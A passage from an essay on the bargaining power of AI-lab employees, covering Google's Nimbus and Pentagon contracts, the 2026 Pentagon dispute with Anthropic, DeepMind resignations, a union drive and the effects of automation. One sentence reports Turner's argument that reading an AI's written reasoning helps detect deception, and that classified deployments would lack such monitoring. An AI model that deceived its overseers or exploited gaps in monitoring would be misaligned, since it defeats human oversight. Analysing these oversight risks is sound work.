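The terms of the contract may also have left managers little to concede. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) reports that technology companies now sign contracts that forbid them to cancel in response to pressure from workers. In 2021 the Israeli finance ministry had said that the terms of Nimbus did not let the companies shut off services because of a boycott. Such a clause weakens workers' bargaining position, because a protest has to hurt the company more than losing the profit on the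 contract and paying the penalty for breaking it would. Managers can also truthfully tell their staff that the contract forbids them to cancel.

The third test involved the main concession employees had won over Maven. On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who six years earlier had advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet", announced the change with another executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together, including on national security.

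In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, but no protest on the scale of 2018 followed the later change to the principles. The change is a problem for Belfield's idea of employees as veto players, because the pledge was the status quo and Google changed it without its employees' agreement.

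Several differences could explain why OpenAI's staff won and Google's lost. At OpenAI, nearly everyone took part, and they could have moved to another employer together. Their demand also suited the company's investors and most of its managers, who stood to lose money if it failed. Google's protesters were a tiny minority asking the company to give up revenue. All of these differences favored OpenAI's staff, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

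Comparing Google in 2018 with Google in 2024 is more useful, because it is at least the same company. Boag and colleagues valued the Maven contract at $9 million. Nimbus was worth more than 130 times as much, although many people saw Maven as a trial run for the $10 billion JEDI contract, so Google may have given up more than $9 million. Google had also cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, which must have made its employees less confident about finding work elsewhere. Publicity does not explain the difference in outcome, since the press covered the Nimbus sit-ins and arrests widely and Google still responded with dismissals. However, the Maven protesters had revealed a secret, while journalists had been writing about Nimbus since 2021. Cost and replaceability seem to explain more here than they did among the cases of 2018.

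### Research on tech-worker activism

Boag and colleagues are the paper's most direct academic critics. They object that Belfield discusses only a handful of well-known protests by technology workers, and that he relies on conditions common to the whole industry, such as weak unions and non-disclosure agreements. They conclude that he has no convincing theory of why some campaigns succeed and others fail. The criticism about industry-wide conditions is the more damaging, because such conditions do not explain why Google and Amazon responded so differently to their staff in 2018.

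They describe their own study as descriptive, and it does not supply the missing theory. They classify 150 actions from an archive kept by the group Collective Action in Tech. The group finds actions mainly by searching English-language news, so the archive is unlikely to include protests that no journalist noticed. The three campaigns they examine in detail all succeeded, and without failures for comparison it is hard to tell which features helped.

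Amazon did not act on its employees' 2018 letter about facial recognition. But Boag and colleagues argue that years of research and campaigning, including the letter, had made a moratorium on sales to the police the safe choice when the public mood changed in 2020. On this view, a petition that fails at first can still have an effect later. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since any failed protest might still succeed.

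Nearly half of the archive's white-collar entries are tagged "ethics", compared with 8.6% of its blue-collar entries. This fits Belfield's view that professionals with scarce skills can make demands about matters other than pay, though warehouse and gig workers may simply have more urgent problems.

It is less clear whether activism has declined. Anway, in *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power*, reports that Collective Action in Tech counted nearly 70 actions in 2021, compared with one in 2012. Abdalla found a peak in the late 2010s followed by a fall. Collective Action in Tech covers the whole industry but counts only collective action, while Abdalla looked at Google and Microsoft and included individual acts such as resignations. Abdalla and a second reader found 154 relevant articles among 11,859 from American newspapers, and these described 153 actions.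 Abdalla acknowledges that the later fall might reflect a harsher response from employers or a loss of interest among editors.

Abdalla also argues that successes have become rarer. The newspaper data count actions, not results, so this claim rests on comparing prominent cases, such as Maven and Dragonfly, with later failures. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, builds on Belfield's account of bargaining power and shared culture but writes that resistance "seems to have lessened in recent years". This position paper has no new data and cites Abdalla in support, so the two papers are not independent evidence of a decline.

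Stronger retaliation could explain a decline, if there has been one. In *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) write that firings and other reprisals have become increasingly common. They interviewed 44 organisers, most of them full-time employees of technology companies, from 28 American workplaces. The organisers said that unstable and fragmented workplaces made it hard to act together. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so they cannot easily threaten to leave. Sum and colleagues recruited people who were already organising, and few if any of them may have been AI researchers, so the study is more informative about the colleagues whose support a researcher would need than about the researchers themselves.

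Protest may nevertheless help workers to unionise, and Belfield thought their lack of unions was their greatest weakness. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) ran a regression analysis on their own data set of activism by technology professionals. They found that activism over pay and conditions was more likely six months to a year after activism over social issues at the same company. They suggest that employees first protest because they want their work to benefit society, and that this builds solidarity and creates conflict with managers, which leads them to organise as workers. Something similar seems to have happened at DeepMind, where about 300 London staff were trying to join a union by April 2025, partly over the abandoned weapons pledge. However, the first kind of protest may not cause the second, because a company with unusually political staff or unpopular managers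 might have both anyway.

Abdalla goes further, arguing that current technology activists are moderate by historical standards and would benefit from a "radical flank", a faction with more ambitious aims and more disruptive methods that makes the moderates look reasonable to managers. Abdalla acknowledges that the research on such factions is mixed. Some studies found that they increased support for moderates, while one found that violent factions brought more repression without necessarily preventing progress.

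Abdalla also asked current and former Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in activism to rank possible actions by risk and impact. Only eight people took part, and five completed the full exercise. They generally thought riskier actions had more impact, with a correlation of 0.58. Quitting was an exception. They ranked it as the second riskiest category but in the lower half for impact, although they thought leaving in open protest did much more than leaving quietly. The low impact rating is unfavourable to Belfield's theory, which centres on this tactic, but it reflects the opinions of a few activists, most of whom were probably thinking of one person resigning, not 700 threatening to leave together. The Nimbus sit-ins were more disruptive than the Maven letter, but about 50 people lost their jobs over them and the contract continued.

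## Pentagon contracts, resignations and automated research in 2026

In 2026 the US government threatened to bar an AI company from defence business because it limited how the armed forces could use its models. After that, if employees at other laboratories wanted their managers to refuse military work, their pressure had to outweigh the risk of government punishment as well as the value of a contract.

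### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Much of what is known about how employees responded comes from *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay published on 15 July by Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the company's military work. Turner (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 9 January gave all AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop those limits by 27 February or be labelled a "supply chain risk".

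Anthropic refused, and OpenAI announced its own deal on the day of the deadline. OpenAI claimed that the deal protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon then ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic sued, and a judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

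Employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it in court. The non-profit Protect Democracy drafted a brief in which AI professionals told the court that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Researchers at OpenAI and Google signed it, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Eighteen signatories came from Google DeepMind, and Turner had recruited eight of them. Turner also sent Google's lawyers several memos urging the company to file its own brief. Google did not file one, but Microsoft did.

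The New York Times reported on 18 March, in an article that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract, Project Maven, in 2018 after its staff protested. The brief reminded them of those protests, and some feared that Google might back out again. That the protests still worried officials eight years later is good evidence for Belfield's suggestion that the community had "perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the military and technology companies.

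### The campaign inside Google

Turner began his campaign in January, after federal immigration agents killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He doubted that petitions, sit-ins or even the resignation of 100 ordinary engineers would sway the company. He thought AI teams depended on "a few hard-to-replace stars", so he looked for one person whose departure would seriously damage Google. He chose Dean, who helped lead work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

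This applies Belfield's theory of scarcity to one man. Turner had a practical reason not to rely on a larger group. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could break it up by offering its senior members large retention bonuses. If a few accepted, the others would no longer know who was still willing to leave.

As the campaign's focus shifted to the Pentagon, Turner gathered about 250 signatures for a petition asking Dean to act, from staff at DeepMind and Google's research division. He also wrote a 25-page proposal that would have barred some military uses and created a body to review government contracts. At lunch on 17 March he suggested that Dean lead this body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Neither gave him an assessment of it.

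He had no more success with prominent researchers outside the company. At a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in February, Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, agreed to seek a statement supporting Anthropic. The association promised its members a poll, and a show of hands in the hall was almost unanimous. The association then dropped the poll and issued no statement. According to Turner, its interim director's reasons included that Anthropic had already announced its refusal.

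The episode fits poorly with Belfield's account of expert influence. These researchers had credibility, access to officials and a long record of agreement on autonomous weapons, and the question was urgent, yet they stayed silent. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason. But he gives only his own side of these exchanges, and the people he criticises may have acted in ways he couldn't see.

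In late April more than 600 Google employees wrote to Pichai, asking Google to reject all classified work. They included about 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents who signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The employees called rejecting this work "the only way to guarantee" that the company would not become associated with inhumane uses. According to a summary on daily.dev, they reasoned that Google could not monitor or limit what the military did with its models on classified networks cut off from the outside.

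Google signed anyway, and the press reported the deal on 27 and 28 April. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract permits "any lawful government purpose", which covers planning missions and choosing targets. Turner says that the contract's language on autonomous weapons and surveillance is not binding, that Google cannot veto particular uses, and that Google agreed to change safety filters at the government's request. He learned of the signing from a group chat, and says Google never announced it internally.

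On 1 May the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

Hassabis told staff that Google's AI principles had not changed and that it still weighed whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objects that Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 announcement that removed the ban on weapons work. But Turner also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and he counts this in the company's favour. Reviewers can assess a bid to build drones because they know what it is for, but they can't assess the uses under a general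 licence if the customer chooses them later and in secret.

### Who left, and what it cost Google

Turner resigned after the signing and did not join a competitor. When he published his essay, the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. In June, Collins (2026) took the headline *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* from Mayrhofer's complaint.

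Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, had been trying to persuade colleagues since August 2025, when she returned from maternity leave. She wrote to her team about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She told Breese that the company deleted links she posted internally if they contained the word "genocide", on the grounds that it was aggressive. She signed the April letter to Pichai. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

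Liguori's account is also one-sided, though openDemocracy, which co-published Breese's article, saw Liguori's letter to her team. Google has said that its work for Israel is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

She won a concession after leaving. Her contract banned her from criticising Google for life, but she spoke to the press anyway. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who criticised it after they left. Google also changed new employees' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers wanted it to amend existing ones too. Belfield had listed non-disclosure agreements among employees' weaknesses, and Google's promise not to enforce a related restriction makes the next public resignation less risky. Google could make this concession without giving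 up any customer contract.

Dean's resignation, the one that would have mattered most to Turner's plan, came too late to affect the deal. On 5 August, he announced that he was leaving with several colleagues to found a company called Discovery Loop, in which Google would invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner praised the departure as consistent with Dean's pledge but acknowledged that no public information connected it with the Pentagon. Whatever Dean's motives, Google kept a financial interest in his work. Investing in a star researcher's new company softens the loss for the former employer, which has no such option when the researcher joins a rival.

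By August several top researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, had left for competing laboratories, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google was therefore losing people it badly needed, but mostly not because of protest. The people who resigned publicly over the Pentagon deal seem to have been easier for Google to lose, and Turner at least took nothing to a competitor. Belfield's theory works only if the employees who object are also the ones rivals want.

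### The attempt to form a union

On 5 May, DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Belfield had considered the lack of a union their greatest weakness. The CWU said its members wanted to end Israel's and the US military's use of Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals* reported 98% support, but only CWU members had voted. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize".

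Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm they had enough support for a ballot covering roughly 1,000 staff. A CWU official said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED.

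The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two anonymous union supporters for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. They wanted a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. They said Google's position was that staff could bargain over matters such as hours and holiday but not over which contracts to work on. Google has a strong legal argument, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. Winning the ballot therefore might not give the unions a right to negotiate over Pentagon contracts.

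### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

Every factor that might explain the difference had moved against the employees.

| Factor | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $9 million, with the chance of a $10 billion cloud contract later | Part of a much larger market: the Pentagon's AI budget for 2027 is $54.6 billion |
| Willing suppliers | At least Amazon and Microsoft | Eight companies by 1 May |
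| Government pressure | No comparable threat | A deadline in July, and Anthropic's punishment as a warning |
| Managers' views | Willing to publish a ban on weapons work | Had already dropped the ban, though Dean supported Anthropic in court |
| Staff support | 3,100 to 4,000 signatures; at most about 5% of staff | Over 600 signatures; about 0.3% of the parent company's staff in 2024 |

Because all five factors changed together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. They also affect one another. For example, fewer people may have signed because Google had dismissed the Nimbus protesters, or because they expected managers to ignore signatories.

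The government's threat requires a change to the earlier illustration of replacement costs. Managers who care only about money should now refuse a contract when

expected departures × cost of replacing each person > value of the contract + expected cost of government retaliation.

For Google, which has large government contracts and faces antitrust cases, the last term could easily have been larger than the contract. If so, even a protest as large as the one in 2018 might have failed.

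Anthropic's refusal suggests that managers' views mattered a great deal, because the company faced the threat directly and still said no. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its employees would rather not work with the Pentagon than allow uses that might undermine democratic values, according to a DeepMind union member writing in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*. Anthropic's staff may have influenced the decision, but they did not have to force it on unwilling managers. The punishment did not ruin the company. In August, Axios described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google's managers could not have known in April that this would happen.

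The signing is also harder to reconcile with the veto-player argument than Maven was, because an actor with a veto should be able to block a change to the status quo. In 2018 Google's employees were trying to end an existing contract, whereas in April 2026 they were trying to stop Google from agreeing to supply its models for classified use on these terms, and they knew about the negotiations in advance.

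Turner accepts that the Pentagon would probably have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied it anyway. He hoped that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might refuse together. But OpenAI had signed two months before Google did, so a joint refusal would by then have required OpenAI to give up its contract.

### Different fears and different demands

The employees who opposed Google's deal disagreed about what to demand. The petition to Dean sought protection from surveillance only for Americans, which matched Anthropic's limits, and Turner later regretted that it asked for so little. The letter to Pichai opposed all classified work, and Turner signed it although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place. The CWU went further and wanted two countries' armed forces to stop using Google's AI altogether, so a company could have satisfied the petitioners and still faced a dispute with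 the union.

A wider division separates people who object to what AI does now from people who fear losing control of it later. Biddle contrasts Liguori with a wave of researchers who had resigned because they feared AI might turn against humanity. One of the DeepMind employees Steinhorn interviewed thought Americans in the industry worried more about human extinction than about military contracts, though that worry could also lead them to form unions.

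The two fears can support the same demand. Turner argues that military use makes a loss of control more likely, because one of the best ways to detect deception by an AI system is to read its written reasoning, and a classified data centre would by default have no staff trained to do so. In her resignation letter, Liguori discussed weapons but also called racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions "a terrible idea".

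But people with different fears may disagree about which companies to support. In February and March, opponents of military AI wanted other companies to copy Anthropic. Liguori's objection to racing, however, applies to Anthropic as much as to Google. Someone who cares mainly about autonomous weapons might reasonably see Anthropic as the best employer in the industry, while someone who cares mainly about losing control of AI might want its staff to leave.

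Anthropic's employees may have different worries again. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Anthropic's staff were unusually devoted to Amodei, but that some were becoming interested in organising, in certain cases because they feared corporate arrangements that would centralise power. If this outsider's impression is right, staff at several laboratories could form unions and still lack the shared policy goal that an epistemic community requires.

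### Whether automation makes researchers easier to replace

Leading AI researchers were still scarce in 2026. Competing laboratories were hiring Google's best people, and Turner writes that researchers who change laboratories usually receive a very large bonus. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind had not laid anyone off in years and that its human resources staff worried about losing people. Her sources wanted a union, so they had reason to emphasise their value, but the departures to competitors support their account.

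AI agents were meanwhile doing some of the research. Automation could make losing staff less harmful to a laboratory, because agents could immediately cover part of a departing researcher's work, or more harmful, because each remaining person directs more work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and agents begin doing half of each researcher's work. If the laboratory wants only as much research as before, it needs 50 people and no longer has to fear a threat by 40 of them to leave. If it wants as much research as it can get, it keeps all 100 and doubles its output, so it loses twice as much research as before with each departure.

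Laboratories racing one another are more likely to want the extra research that automation makes possible, so automation may strengthen researchers' position for a while. If agents did nine-tenths of the work, a laboratory would lose ten times as much research from each departure as it would without agents. Once agents could do all the work, it would lose none. On these assumptions, researchers' power would keep growing until shortly before it disappeared, giving them little warning.

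The gain would probably not be shared equally. People who do well-defined tasks would become replaceable first, while those who decide what to investigate would become more valuable. That would make Turner's approach of finding one indispensable person more promising than a petition with thousands of names. The outcome would also depend on a few senior people, who may be rich enough to resign but have more to lose by opposing the company they helped to build.

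Liguori, by contrast, argues for collective action. She told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance, so their owners cannot withstand a strike. In 2020, Belfield had made the same argument about online services. Automation could weaken this argument, because a company can hold out longer against a strike if its AI agents can do some of the maintenance.

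The DeepMind employees Steinhorn interviewed concluded that they should unionise before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable. The timing makes sense even if their power is still growing, because they can't know when it will peak. An agreement negotiated with a union would also be harder to withdraw than the 2018 weapons pledge, which Google's managers wrote and later removed on their own.
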